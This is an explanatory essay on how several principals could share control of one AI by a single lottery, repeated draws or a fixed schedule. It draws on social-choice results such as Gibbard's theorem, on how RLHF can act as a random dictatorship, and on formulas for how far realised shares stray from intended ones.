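# One Lottery or Many Small Lotteries for Control of a Shared AI

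## Sharing control of an AI by lot

Sharing control by lot is a way for several people or groups who want different things to use one powerful AI. Each has a right to a known fraction of the control, and a random draw determines whose instructions the AI follows. The parties can draw once and give the winner full control, or draw again for each new stretch of work or block of resources. They can also divide the AI by a fixed plan, without any draw. Each party gets the same amount of control on average under all three arrangements, but the choice affects the range of possible outcomes, the opportunities for cheating and the amount of useful work the AI finishes.

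People have long drawn lots for things that don't divide well. In *Taming Chance*, a set of lectures on decisions by lottery, Elster (1987) cites the soldiers in John's gospel who split Jesus's garments four ways but cast lots for the seamless coat, because cutting it would have ruined it. An AI is partly like the coat, because although its hours and processors divide easily, a research programme that needs three years of steady direction doesn't.

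People debate who should control AI because so few people do now. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note that a small number of decision-makers still make many of the consequential design choices. They want everyone affected to have a say at each stage, from whether to build a system to how it behaves in use. In their model, a deployed AI works like a voting rule. It takes in a request and the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and returns one outcome. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should carry. Lots are used after the parties have agreed on both.

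### Three principals and 1,800 days

Suppose an AI will work for 1,800 days. Three *principals*, meaning people or groups whose wishes the AI should serve, have agreed on their *shares* of control. A share, written p, is the fraction of control due to a principal. A's share is 50%, B's is 30% and C's is 20%. A *draw* picks one principal at random, with chances equal to the shares, for example by taking a ball from an urn that holds five balls for A, three for B and two for C. Each draw assigns control of one *parcel*, which can be a single decision, a stretch of time or a block of resources. The winner is that parcel's *controller*, and a *term* is the time a controller has before the next draw.

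Under *one decisive draw*, a single ball determines who directs the AI for all 1,800 days. Although C's average is 360 days, C has a one in five chance of directing the AI throughout and a four in five chance of never directing it.

With *independent draws*, each parcel gets a fresh draw that earlier results don't affect. If the 1,800 days are divided into 60 terms of 30 days, C still averages 360 days, or 12 terms, but the results now bunch around that figure. About 93% of the time C wins between 7 and 17 terms, so its *realised share*, the fraction of control it actually gets, is between roughly 12% and 28%. The chance that C wins nothing is 0.8 to the power of 60, about 1.5 in a million. A variance formula gives the spread for other numbers of parcels. However, if some terms are much longer than others, or one result affects the next, 60 draws may spread the outcomes as widely as 20 equal,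 independent draws would, in which case the *effective number of draws* is 20.

A *schedule* is a fixed order of controllers that keeps the running totals close to the shares. Repeating the order A, B, A, C, A, B, A, C, A, B six times gives C the fourth and eighth term in every ten, or 12 terms in total. Ancient Athens used a similar system, in which each of ten tribes governed the city for 35 days a year. A *partition* is any division that gives each principal its share of the parcels for certain, in any order. C could take its 360 days in one block, or have a fifth of the AI's computing power on each of the 1,800 days.

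The *switching cost* is the working time or value lost when control passes to a different principal. The alternating order above changes the controller at all 59 boundaries between terms. Independent draws change it about 37 times on average, because the same principal wins two draws in a row 38% of the time. There are two handovers if each principal takes its days in one block, and none if there is one decisive draw.

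### Why the draw leaves no reason to lie

Each of these draws is a *random dictatorship*, a rule that picks one participant at random and does what that participant wants. The rule is unusual in that, in a single choice, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The standard treatment is Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Suppose the AI's next term can go to flood forecasting, vaccine design or a telescope survey. Principals A, B and C put five, three and two paper ballots in a hat, each ranking the three projects. Someone draws one ballot, and the AI works on its top-ranked project. C wants the telescope survey. If one of C's ballots is drawn, C gets the survey only if that ballot ranks it first. If another principal's ballot is drawn, C's rankings don't matter. So lying can hurt C but never help it. In an ordinary vote, C might expect the survey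 to lose and back vaccine design to keep flood forecasting out.

Gibbard also proved that very few other rules have this property, which he called strategy-proofness. Every strategy-proof rule that turns rankings into chances is a random mixture of two kinds of simpler rule. In a "unilateral" rule, only one person's ballot affects the result. In a "duple" rule, the result always comes from the same fixed pair of options. For example, the group could pick two projects at random and take a majority vote between them. Nobody has a reason to lie there either, but everybody might rank both projects below the third. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another (Pareto optimality), the only strategy-proof rules are random mixtures of dictatorships. The mixture can have any weights, such as 50%, 30% and 20%.

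The proof has conditions, and some of them pinch:

- The group picks exactly one option from a finite list.
- Each participant ranks the options strictly, with no ties, and can't express how strongly it prefers one to another.
- Participants compare gambles by expected utility, the average of the values of the possible results weighted by their chances.
- The guarantee covers one person lying alone. It doesn't cover a group that agrees on what to write.

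Ties are likely in practice, since C may not care at all about much of what the AI could do. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker version of strategy-proofness.

The rule's drawback relates to the last condition on the list, since the draw can leave every principal worse off than a compromise would. Suppose each principal values its own favourite project at 1, the other two favourites at 0, and a fourth, compromise project at 0.6. The draw is then worth 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C, so all three would do better with the compromise. Yet each principal, acting alone, should still put its own favourite first. Gibbard showed more generally that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that never passes up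 such a gain must make one fixed person dictator. To get the gain, the principals have to talk to each other first. One way to arrange this is *proportional chances voting*, in which they negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes.

Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. That seems too harsh in the case of A, B and C, who have already agreed that each has a right to a fixed amount of control. A rule that hands out control in those amounts gives them what they agreed to, although the missed compromises are still a real loss.

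Gibbard's result is about a single choice, so it fits one decisive draw well, because a plan for all 1,800 days can count as one option. With 60 draws, each term is a separate choice, and honesty is safe only if what a principal wants in one term doesn't depend on who controls the others. If the telescope survey needs two terms in a row, for example, C would like to know who comes next before deciding what to ask for, so no single ballot is best in every case.

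### A hundred seats and one governor

The contrast between one draw and many appears in an earlier proposal about elections. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) suggested that citizens vote in local districts much as they do now. Officials would then draw one ballot at random in each district, and the candidate named on it would win. A candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning the seat.

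Drawing the winner by lot can produce a strange result in any one district, but it mostly doesn't across a legislature. Amar calculated in a footnote that in a chamber of 100 seats, a party with 5% support in every district would win between two and eight seats at least 90% of the time and would be shut out less than 0.6% of the time. Here the seats are the parcels, and each is drawn independently. The same footnote also describes a partition in which the party's voters fill five districts and live nowhere else, so the party always wins exactly five seats. The spread of results widens as each district more closely resembles the whole electorate.

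Amar refused to use the method for a governor. A state has only one, so the law of averages can't help, and an eccentric who could do little harm among fifty assembly members could paralyse the state as governor. This argument gives only limited support for preferring many draws to one for an AI, because a legislator chosen by lot votes alongside everyone else, while C commands the whole AI when it wins a 30-day term, like a governor with a short term. Amar also warned that taking turns is dangerous when one office-holder can do serious damage. C's position is closer to a legislator's if the parcels are blocks of computing power that different principals direct at the same time. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because Amar's legislature passes bills by majority vote, so a party with a fifth of the seats doesn't get its way on a fifth of the laws. He rejected lotteries on individual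 bills because the losers could bring the same proposal back the next day and hope for a better draw.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defended lottery voting for a group's own decisions, which Amar wouldn't do. He wanted to separate political equality from majority rule. If the group draws one vote at random and acts on it, every voter has an equal chance of being decisive, but voters on the larger side are more likely to get their way because an option's chance of winning is proportional to the votes for it. Saunders thinks this is right. In one of his examples, three-quarters of a town always want the cheaper policy and one-quarter always want the more beautiful one. Over four decisions, majority rule gives the second group nothing. Tossing a coin each time gives it half, which is too much for a quarter of the town. Drawing a vote gives it one decision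 in four on average.

Lottery voting gives proportional results only on average. The chance that the smaller group loses all four draws is 0.75 to the power of four, or about 32%. Saunders accepts that proportional results aren't guaranteed and relies on there being enough decisions for everyone to win sometimes. He thinks lottery voting suits only groups with a permanent minority that would otherwise always lose, and conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible. Where majorities shift from one issue to the next, he would usually keep majority rule.

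A, B and C fit his description fairly well. If they voted with weights of 50, 30 and 20, A could never lose outright, because B and C together could only tie. The lottery can handle unequal shares because, as Saunders notes, the group can give some people more votes.

Elster listed similar advantages, including honest voting and no permanently unrepresented minority, but still opposed the idea. He objected that representatives would have no time to learn from experience, that policies with large majority support would often be reversed after the next election, and that even a tiny chance of a lunatic fringe taking power is too much. The last objection has less force when only three known principals are in the lottery. The other two apply to an AI with 60 terms at least as much as to a parliament.

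### Chances read as shares of time

C's 20% can mean a one-in-five chance of controlling the AI all the time or control of it on a fifth of the days. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) treats the two as mathematically identical. It studies groups that have to combine several mutually exclusive options, such as a public television station dividing its airtime between languages. The group chooses a set of weights that add up to 1, which can be the chances in a lottery, slices of a timetable or portions of a budget.

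A 20% chance of 1,800 days and a certain 360 days score the same for C because each person's satisfaction is the total weight on the options that person likes. This holds as long as each extra day of control is worth as much as the last and C cares only about the average. Suppose C's telescope survey is worthless unless it runs for 600 days. A partition would give C 360 useless days, while a single draw would give C a one-in-five chance of finishing the survey.

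Aziz and colleagues use two axioms to define what each person can demand. Individual Fair Share treats each of n people as the owner of 1/n of the decision power, so each must like the result at least 1/n of the time, or with a probability of at least 1/n. Unanimous Fair Share extends this to groups. If a tenth of the people have identical preferences, they must like the result at least a tenth of the time. The group version is necessary when people hold unequal shares. If we treat the ten ballots in the hat as ten people, five of whom think like A, three like B and two like C, Individual Fair Share guarantees C only 10%, while Unanimous Fair Share guarantees the full 20%.

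Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong had already proved that no rule in this setting can be efficient and strategy-proof and also give everyone an Individual Fair Share. Aziz and colleagues look at which of the three to relax. One of their rules slightly changes random dictatorship. Each person places their 1/n on whichever of the options they like has the most support from others. If B and C both like vaccine design as much as their own pet projects, B's 30% and C's 20% both go to it, and each gets an option they like half the time. The rule remains strategy-proof and guarantees group shares, but sometimes misses a mixture that would be better for everyone. Another rule maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. It is efficient and protects groups even better, but people can gain by lying about what they like.

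Bachmann and colleagues extend the group idea to AI systems that make long runs of decisions, proposing that a group with x% of the stakeholders, suitably weighted, should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Every arrangement for A, B and C meets this standard on average, but only the schedule and the partition guarantee that the actual outcome meets it. One decisive draw leaves C below 20% of the decisions 80% of the time. Sixty independent draws leave C below 20% about 45% of the time, and in slightly more than half of those cases C is only one or two terms short.

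## When the number of draws makes no difference

Some principals care only about the average value they get from the AI, so 20% on average is as good to them as 20% for certain. One draw and sixty draws can then be worth exactly the same, so a designer should check first whether the principals have this preference.

The proof takes two lines. Let v₁ be the value to C of controlling the first 30-day term, v₂ the value of controlling the second, and so on. Let x₁ be the fraction of the first term that C controls: 1 if C wins it, 0 if C loses it, and 0.2 if C has a fifth of the computing power throughout. C's total value V and its expected (average) value E[V] are then:

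V = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₆₀x₆₀

E[V] = v₁E[x₁] + v₂E[x₂] + … + v₆₀E[x₆₀] = p(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆₀)

The first line holds if value adds up across parcels and is proportional to control. The second holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the items are correlated. Every x averages p under one decisive draw, independent draws or a constant share of computing power. E[V] depends on the draws only through these averages, so it is the same in all three cases.

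A partition gives a principal the same expected value as the draws only if its parcels contain that principal's share of the total value, as the principal counts it. Suppose the AI improves over time, so that each of the first 30 terms is worth 1 to C and each of the last 30 is worth 3, for a total of 120. C can expect 24 from one draw, from 60 draws or from a fifth of the computing power. The alternating schedule also gives C 24, since six of its 12 terms come early and six come late. But if C takes its 12 terms in one block, it gets 12 by going first and 36 by going last, even though either block is 20% of the terms.

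C may also gain or lose when somebody else is in control. Its expected value is then no longer p times the total, because it includes C's gains and losses under A and B, weighted by their chances. The number of draws still makes no difference, provided that these conditions hold:

- Before the first draw, C's chance of controlling each parcel is p.
- The value of a parcel to C doesn't depend on who controls the other parcels.
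- A fifth of the control over a parcel is worth a fifth as much as all of it.
- C cares about the average result and not about how far the actual result might fall below it.
- No controller can change later parcels, the shares or the draws.
- Handovers cost nothing.
- The principals ask for the same things under every arrangement.

If any of these conditions fails, the number of draws can matter. Aziz and colleagues assume that people simply like or dislike each outcome. They acknowledge that this rules out complementarities, where one outcome is worth more alongside another, and that the assumption is less natural for television programmes or library funding than for club meetings.

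Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out the straight-line condition for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A designer can measure satisfaction at each step and add it up, measure it once for a whole run, or measure it on the average of many runs. The same behaviour is best under all three measures if satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards, but the best behaviour can differ if satisfaction is curved. A company that processes many videos a day can reasonably judge its system by average power use and delay, but a patient who has a treatment once wants to know how good their own result is likely to be. A, B and C are more like the patient, because the 1,800 days will happen only once.

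### One vector for the effects of a model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the equality for AI models that answer many separate requests. Each request, or query, is a choice between two options. Each option has a list of numerical features, and each person gives every feature a weight. An option's value to a person is the weighted sum of its features.

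Suppose A, B and C share an AI that keeps choosing between pairs of jobs that differ in health benefit and scientific discovery. Two kinds of choice come up equally often. In the first, job one brings 2 more units of health than job two and 1 fewer of discovery. In the second, job one brings 1 more unit of health and 2 fewer of discovery. A weights health at 3 and discovery at 1, B weights both at 1, and C weights health at 1 and discovery at 3.

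To find a model's *impact*, take the feature differences for a query and multiply them by the model's probability of picking the first option, minus one half. Then average over all the queries the model will face. Subtracting one half makes a coin toss the baseline, with an impact of zero. In symbols, with α for the feature differences, q for the probability and ψ for the impact:

ψ = E[α(q − ½)]

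A person's welfare is the weighted sum of the entries in the impact ψ. The weights can differ between people, but each person's weights are the same for every query, so they can come outside the average, which makes the formula linear. The table shows what each controller would choose and what that choice is worth to each person.

| Who controls | Impact (health, discovery) | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
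|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: job one both times | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B: job one, then job two | (0.25, 0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C: job two both times | (−0.75, 0.75) | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | (0.30, −0.15) | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The last row is the expected result of one decisive draw. Drawing a new principal for every query gives the same total. In the first kind of choice, both A and B want job one, so the AI picks it 80% of the time. In the second kind, only A wants it, so the AI picks it 50% of the time. The second kind therefore adds nothing to the impact, and the first adds half of 0.3 × (2, −1), which is (0.30, −0.15).

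Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for any number of people, features and queries. A person's expected welfare depends only on the expected impact, so it is the same whether the lottery draws one person for the whole deployment or one for each query. Both lotteries are also strategyproof, as long as the designer sets the chances before anyone reports their preferences. With linear preferences like these, other rules are strategyproof too, such as a separate vote on each query in which extra support never hurts an option. Gibbard's theorem excludes most such rules because it assumes people may rank the outcomes in any order.

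### Compiling the lottery into a single model

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single fixed model can match the average impact of either lottery, so a designer doesn't have to train a separate model for each principal and pick among them at random. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so any weighted average of achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit. Each impact inside the set's boundary corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters, ignoring any features that never differ between options. A designer can therefore compute the lottery's expected impact and then find the model that produces it.

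For A, B and C, that model gives health a weight of about 0.92 and discovery a weight of about 0.46. It scores a pair of jobs by the weighted difference s and picks job one with probability eˢ/(1 + eˢ), the standard logistic formula. The scores are about 1.39 for the first kind of choice and 0 for the second, giving the required 80% and 50%. If everyone agrees about every query, the target lies on the boundary. Complete certainty there would require infinite weights, but finite weights can get as close as the designer likes.

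This is attractive for an AI that answers many short, unrelated requests, because there are no handovers and no winner has to be drawn. But the match with the lottery is weaker than the example suggests, because the example has only two kinds of query and two features. With thousands of queries and 15 features, the compiled model reproduces the lottery's total effect on each feature but may not give C's side a 20% chance on every query. A principal with a right to a fifth of each decision could reasonably object. The guarantee is also exact only if the features stay fixed during training and the designer knows which queries will come up.

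### Training on pooled feedback

Something close to this lottery may already happen in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of responses, and developers train a model on the pooled comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that fits these comparisons and then chooses its answers with the probabilities it has learned. If the mix of queries in use matches the mix in training, the model's impact equals that of picking a labeller at random for each query and doing what that labeller would do.

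This is because, when training settles, the model's choice frequencies match the labellers' on average, with each query weighted by its feature differences. The impact is that same weighted average. If each labeller always picks the option they prefer, and their proportion of the labels is the same for every query, the result is a random dictatorship. The shares then depend on who did the labelling. If A's staff supplied half the labels, A has a 50% share, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

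Real labellers are inconsistent when two options are close in value, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their preferences. In the standard statistical model of choice, C chooses job two about 73% of the time in the first kind of choice, where its values for the two jobs differ by 1, and about 99% of the time in the second, where they differ by 5. C would pull the model further towards discovery by labelling as if it cared more. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always helps the labeller in this setting, and that no amount is best because exaggerating slightly more always helps further.

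Another step in standard RLHF can destroy proportionality. Developers train the model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to the labels, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the best model under this objective raises the population's preference shares to a power, typically between the 10th and the 100th. At the 10th power, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% if the starting model favours neither side. In the first kind of choice, this step would cut the chance of C's side from 20% to about one in a million. Slocum and colleagues propose a modified penalty with a setting that restores the original proportions, although they got the best performance between that setting and the usual one.

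Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, find an even sharper effect when there is no penalty. With two options, the one that a bare majority prefers is chosen every time. They also show that with three or more options, pooled comparisons may not reveal what share of labellers puts each option first. Suppose half the labellers rank flood forecasting first, vaccine design second and the telescope last, while the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank vaccine design first, flood forecasting second and the telescope last, and the other half reverse that order. The pooled data are identical, even though vaccine design is nobody's first choice in the first case and is the first choice of half the labellers in the second. A developer who wants training to respect the shares has to ask for first choices or record who gave each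 label.

### How much welfare the lottery can lose

A random dictatorship can lose almost all the welfare that a model could have provided. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever each person's chance of being picked, provided that at least two people count towards total welfare and the possible impacts vary in at least two directions. Suppose A and B agree on some issue, and C wants the opposite four times as strongly. If C counts for 20% of total welfare and A and B together count for 80%, the gains and losses cancel out. All three also want a little more of something else, which the AI can't pursue while it is pushing hard on the disputed issue. The best model would work on this shared goal. Any of the three, as dictator, would instead have the AI push hard for their side of the dispute, and total welfare would end up close to zero.

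Not every training method must risk unlimited loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. For Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no rival can beat in head-to-head comparisons, they calculate that this ratio is at most about 2.34 under one plausible assumption about how often people choose the worse option.

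The losses were smaller when Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on four sets of people's real choices. They estimated each person's weights from that person's comparisons, gave everyone an equal chance in the lottery, and compared the result with the model that maximised total welfare. The last column below gives the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares of people on each choice. It would be 1 if everyone agreed and 0 if every choice split evenly.

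| Data | What people chose between | Features | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Two chatbot responses | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is larger when people agree less. Three principals who want different things from an AI probably resemble the Moral Machine participants more than the people choosing kidney patients. The kidney participants mostly disagreed about how much a feature matters and seldom about whether it is good or bad. In the job example, the lottery loses 54% of the best total if each principal's welfare is weighted by that principal's share. The samples range from 19 people for food rescue to 2,387 for Community Alignment.

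Linear preferences fit the data fairly well. Adding squared terms clearly improved predictions only for the kidney data. Across the four data sets, a designer who treated the more complicated preferences as linear would have lost between 0.9% and 4.0% of welfare.

One draw and many draws have the same expected impact, so these losses don't help anyone choose between the two, but they are a reason to consider something other than a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising total welfare while keeping every person above a floor, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the job example, B's choices would achieve this and leave all three principals better off than the lottery would. In the Community Alignment data, the floors protected people whom the lottery harmed, but they also lowered average welfare, and that drop came from a small number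 of participants.

### What expected impact leaves out

Expected impact doesn't show the spread of results. In the job example, one decisive draw gives C −1.5, 1.0 or 1.5, never the average of −0.15. With a fresh draw for each of several thousand queries, C's result would almost always be near −0.15. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) describes a similar problem with a safety threshold. Its algorithm randomly picks one of two policies, or rules of behaviour, to use for each whole run. The average over the random pick can meet the threshold even when the policy picked falls below it.

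Shuffling the queries also leaves the impact unchanged. It is the same whether C's turns come early or late, in one block or scattered among 59 handovers.

The calculation also assumes that the answer to one query doesn't affect which queries come next. In longer tasks it usually does. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) distinguishes between picking one policy for a whole run and picking again every step or every few steps, and notes that each policy leads to its own mix of situations. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) points out that a policy picked once and then kept may have no equivalent among fixed rules that randomise at each step. A robot in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end, always reaches an end in ten steps if it tosses a coin once to choose a direction and keeps walking that way. If it tosses a coin before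 every step, it reaches an end in ten steps only about once in 512 attempts, even though the chance of going left at each step is 50% in both cases. A telescope survey that needs months of consistent work would have the same problem if there were a new draw every hour, or if a compiled model mixed the principals' wishes at random.

Finally, a controller in this framework can't affect its successors, because the mix of queries is the same whoever wins. But a principal with full use of an AI for 30 days could spend next month's budget, sign long contracts or retrain the AI before handing it over.

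## How far realised shares stray from the intended ones

If no controller can interfere with later draws, chance alone decides how much control each principal gets. C's share averages 20% regardless of the number of draws. A short formula gives the typical distance between C's actual share and that average.

### The square-root law

Score a draw 1 if C wins it and 0 if C loses it, so that the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. C wins with chance p and is then 1 − p above the average, or loses with chance 1 − p and is then p below it. The variance of one draw is therefore:

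p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of wins in n equal draws has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the wins by n turns them into a share and divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread:

spread of the realised share = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For C, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and its square root is 0.4, so the spread is 40 percentage points divided by the square root of n. The table applies this to the 1,800 days.

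| Draws | Length of a term | Spread of C's share | The same spread in days | Chance that C gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 days | 40 points | 720 | 80% |
| 10 | 180 days | 12.6 points | 228 | 11% |
| 60 | 30 days | 5.2 points | 93 | 1.5 in a million |
| 100 | 18 days | 4 points | 72 | 2 in ten billion |
| 1,800 | 1 day | 0.94 points | 17 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 4.3 hours | 0.4 points | 7 | practically zero |

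With one draw, C ends up either 20 points below its intended share or 80 points above it. The spread of 40 points is an average of these misses that gives large ones extra weight. With 60 draws or more, the results roughly follow a bell curve, so C's share is within one spread of 20% about two-thirds of the time and within two spreads about 95% of the time.

Because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, halving it always takes four times as many draws, and most of the reduction comes early. Going from one draw to 60 removes about 35 of the 40 points. Going from 60 to 1,800, which could mean a new controller every morning, removes only about four more.

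The law of large numbers follows from the same formula. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the realised share differs from p by t or more is at most p(1 − p)/(nt²). For any fixed t, this bound falls towards zero as n grows.

The law of large numbers doesn't imply that bad luck will reverse. If C loses the first 20 of 60 terms, it can expect to win 8 of the remaining 40, which would leave it with 13% of the total instead of its intended 20%. More draws would reduce the effect of the early losses on C's share, but C couldn't expect extra wins to make up for them. The typical gap between C's wins and its exact entitlement grows with the number of draws, from about 3 terms in 60 to 40 terms in 10,000. The realised share still approaches the intended one because the total number of terms grows faster than the gap.

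### Choosing the number of draws

A designer can turn the formula around to find how many draws keep a principal within a chosen tolerance t. A bell curve has 95% of its results within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/t²

Keeping C's realised share within 5 points of its intended share 95% of the time takes about 250 draws (3.84 × 0.16/0.0025), or one a week over 1,800 days. Keeping it within 1 point takes about 6,150 draws, or one every seven hours.

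Shares near 50% need the most draws, because p(1 − p) is largest there. Keeping A within 5 points of its intended share with 95% confidence takes about 384 draws, and B takes about 323. Keeping all three principals within 5 points at the same time, with the same confidence, takes roughly 490. These figures use the normal approximation. Chebyshev's inequality doesn't need it, but is so conservative that it gives 1,280 draws for C alone.

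A tolerance in percentage points can make a lottery look fairer to small principals than it is. Suppose a fourth principal, D, has a 1% share. Over 100 draws, D's spread is one percentage point, compared with four for C, but that one point is D's entire share. D has a 37% chance of getting no terms, a 37% chance of getting exactly one and a 26% chance of getting two or more. The spread as a fraction of the principal's share is √((1 − p)/(pn)), which grows as p shrinks. Keeping D's realised share within 25% of its intended share 95% of the time takes about 6,100 draws. C needs only 250 for the same relative accuracy, since 25% of its share is 5 points.

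The designer could add draws without shortening the 30-day terms by splitting the AI's computing power into five equal blocks and holding a separate draw for each block every 30 days. That makes 300 draws and cuts C's spread to 2.3 points. This works only if a fifth of the AI for 30 days is worth about a fifth of the whole AI for 30 days, which isn't true for a job that needs all the processors at once.

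### The chance of getting nothing

A principal with share p loses all n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 1%, A needs 7 draws, B needs 13, C needs 21 and D needs 459. For small shares, the number of draws needed is about 4.6/p.

The chance that C gets nothing falls much faster than the spread does, dropping about tenfold with every 10 extra draws. With 21 draws, C will almost certainly control something, but its spread is still nearly 9 points, close to half its intended share. A designer who promises only that nobody will be left out therefore needs far fewer draws than one who promises proportional results.

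Long gaps are also more common than you would expect from the shut-out figures. Over 60 terms, C has a 58% chance of losing at least 12 in a row, which means at least 360 days without control. A principal whose project needs regular attention needs to consider the longest likely gap as well as the total.

When many principals have small shares, the risk that at least one wins nothing can be high even if the risk for each is low. Suppose 100 principals have 1% each and there are 459 draws. Each principal has less than a 1% chance of winning nothing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. It takes about 917 draws to be 99% sure that everyone wins at least once.

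### A lottery for the European Commission

The political scientists Hubertus Buchstein and Michael Hein ran into this problem with a plan to reform the European Commission, the European Union's executive. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) describes the plan and what went wrong with it. Each of the 27 member states sends one commissioner. As the EU grew, coordination got harder and some jobs became minor, and these usually went to smaller states. In 2009 Buchstein and Hein proposed cutting the Commission to 15 members and holding a weighted lottery every five years to decide which states would send them. Small states would get more weight than their populations would justify.

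Buchstein and Hein argued from the law of large numbers that representation would be essentially proportional to the weights over politically relevant periods. Herberg and Towfigh (2015) make the same argument for political lotteries in general in *Soll König Zufall uns regieren?* ("Should King Chance Rule Us?"). They argue that fair draws favour nobody in the long run, so they lead to neutrality and true representativeness.

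In 2013 Buchstein, Hein and Jünger simulated the Commission lottery and found that it would take 30 lotteries, or 150 years, to reach a 99% chance that every state had sent at least one commissioner. This undercut an argument they had considered central to the plan's legitimacy. Gölz and colleagues explain that the original proposal had overestimated how quickly independent lotteries converge.

The shut-out formula helps explain why. The smallest states had about an 18.7% chance in each lottery, close to C's 20%. Such a state has a 29% chance of sending nobody for 30 years and a 13% chance of sending nobody for 50. That risk takes 23 lotteries, or 115 years, to fall below 1%. It takes longer still to be confident that every state has sent someone.

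No state could hold more than one of the 15 seats at a time, so for any one state the thirty lotteries amounted to 30 draws, not 450, and each draw had two possible results. Similarly, if an AI's principals drew for several blocks of computing power at once and nobody could win more than one, each lottery would be a single draw with two possible results for each principal.

That limit also distorts the shares. The largest EU states had enough weight for more than one of the 15 seats, so a rule of one seat per state made exact proportionality impossible. In an extreme case, if A, B and C drew for three blocks with a limit of one each, every principal would get a third regardless of what was in the urn. In the simulation, the states' chances also differed from their weights in a way that was hard to calculate. Gölz and colleagues would fix both problems by linking the lotteries with cumulative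 rounding, a method that guarantees every state a commissioner within 55 years.

### Parcels of unequal value

The formulas so far give every parcel the same importance. If some matter more, let w₁, w₂ and so on be each parcel's fraction of the total value, so that the weights add up to 1. C's realised share is then the total weight of the parcels it wins, and its variance is:

p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

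With n equal parcels, the expression would be p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of draws is the n that makes the two expressions equal, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Survey statisticians do the same calculation when some respondents count more than others. The blog Healthcare Economist gives their version, Kish's effective sample size, as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this version, the weights don't need to add up to 1.

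Moderate inequality between terms increases the spread only slightly. In the earlier example of an improving AI, where the last 30 terms are each worth three times as much as the first 30, the effective number of terms is 120²/(30 × 1² + 30 × 3²) = 48, and C's spread rises from 5.2 points to 5.8. But if six of the 60 terms are each worth ten times as much as each of the others, the effective number drops to about 20 and the spread rises to 9 points.

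A single dominant decision widens the spread far more. Suppose half of all the value depends on one choice, such as what the AI's successor should be trained to do. The squared weight of that choice is 0.25, so the effective number can't exceed 4, even if the principals hold a million draws for everything else, and C's spread can't fall below 20 points. In general, a parcel with a fraction w of the value limits the effective number to at most 1/w².

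The effective number of draws captures the spread of outcomes but not the shape of their distribution. With four equal draws, C gets nothing 41% of the time. With one draw for half the value and 59 equal draws for the rest, C almost never gets nothing, and averages 60% of the value if it wins the large draw and 10% if it loses. The shut-out formula therefore needs the actual number of draws, and the tolerance formula is unreliable when one parcel is this large.

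Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose C counts each term as worth d times the one before, where d is less than 1. The weights are then proportional to 1, d, d² and so on. If the draws go on forever, these add up to 1/(1 − d) and their squares add up to 1/(1 − d²), so Kish's formula gives:

effective number = (1 + d)/(1 − d)

At d = 0.9 this is 19. C's spread would stay above 9 points even with endless draws, and 60 terms already bring it almost to that limit. With 30-day terms, this applies only if C is quite impatient, valuing a term 12 places later (about a year) at only 28% as much.

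Shortening the terms helps even when adding years doesn't, because the discount applies to each draw. If C is equally impatient but the principals draw every day, d is about 0.9965 and the limit rises from 19 to about 570.

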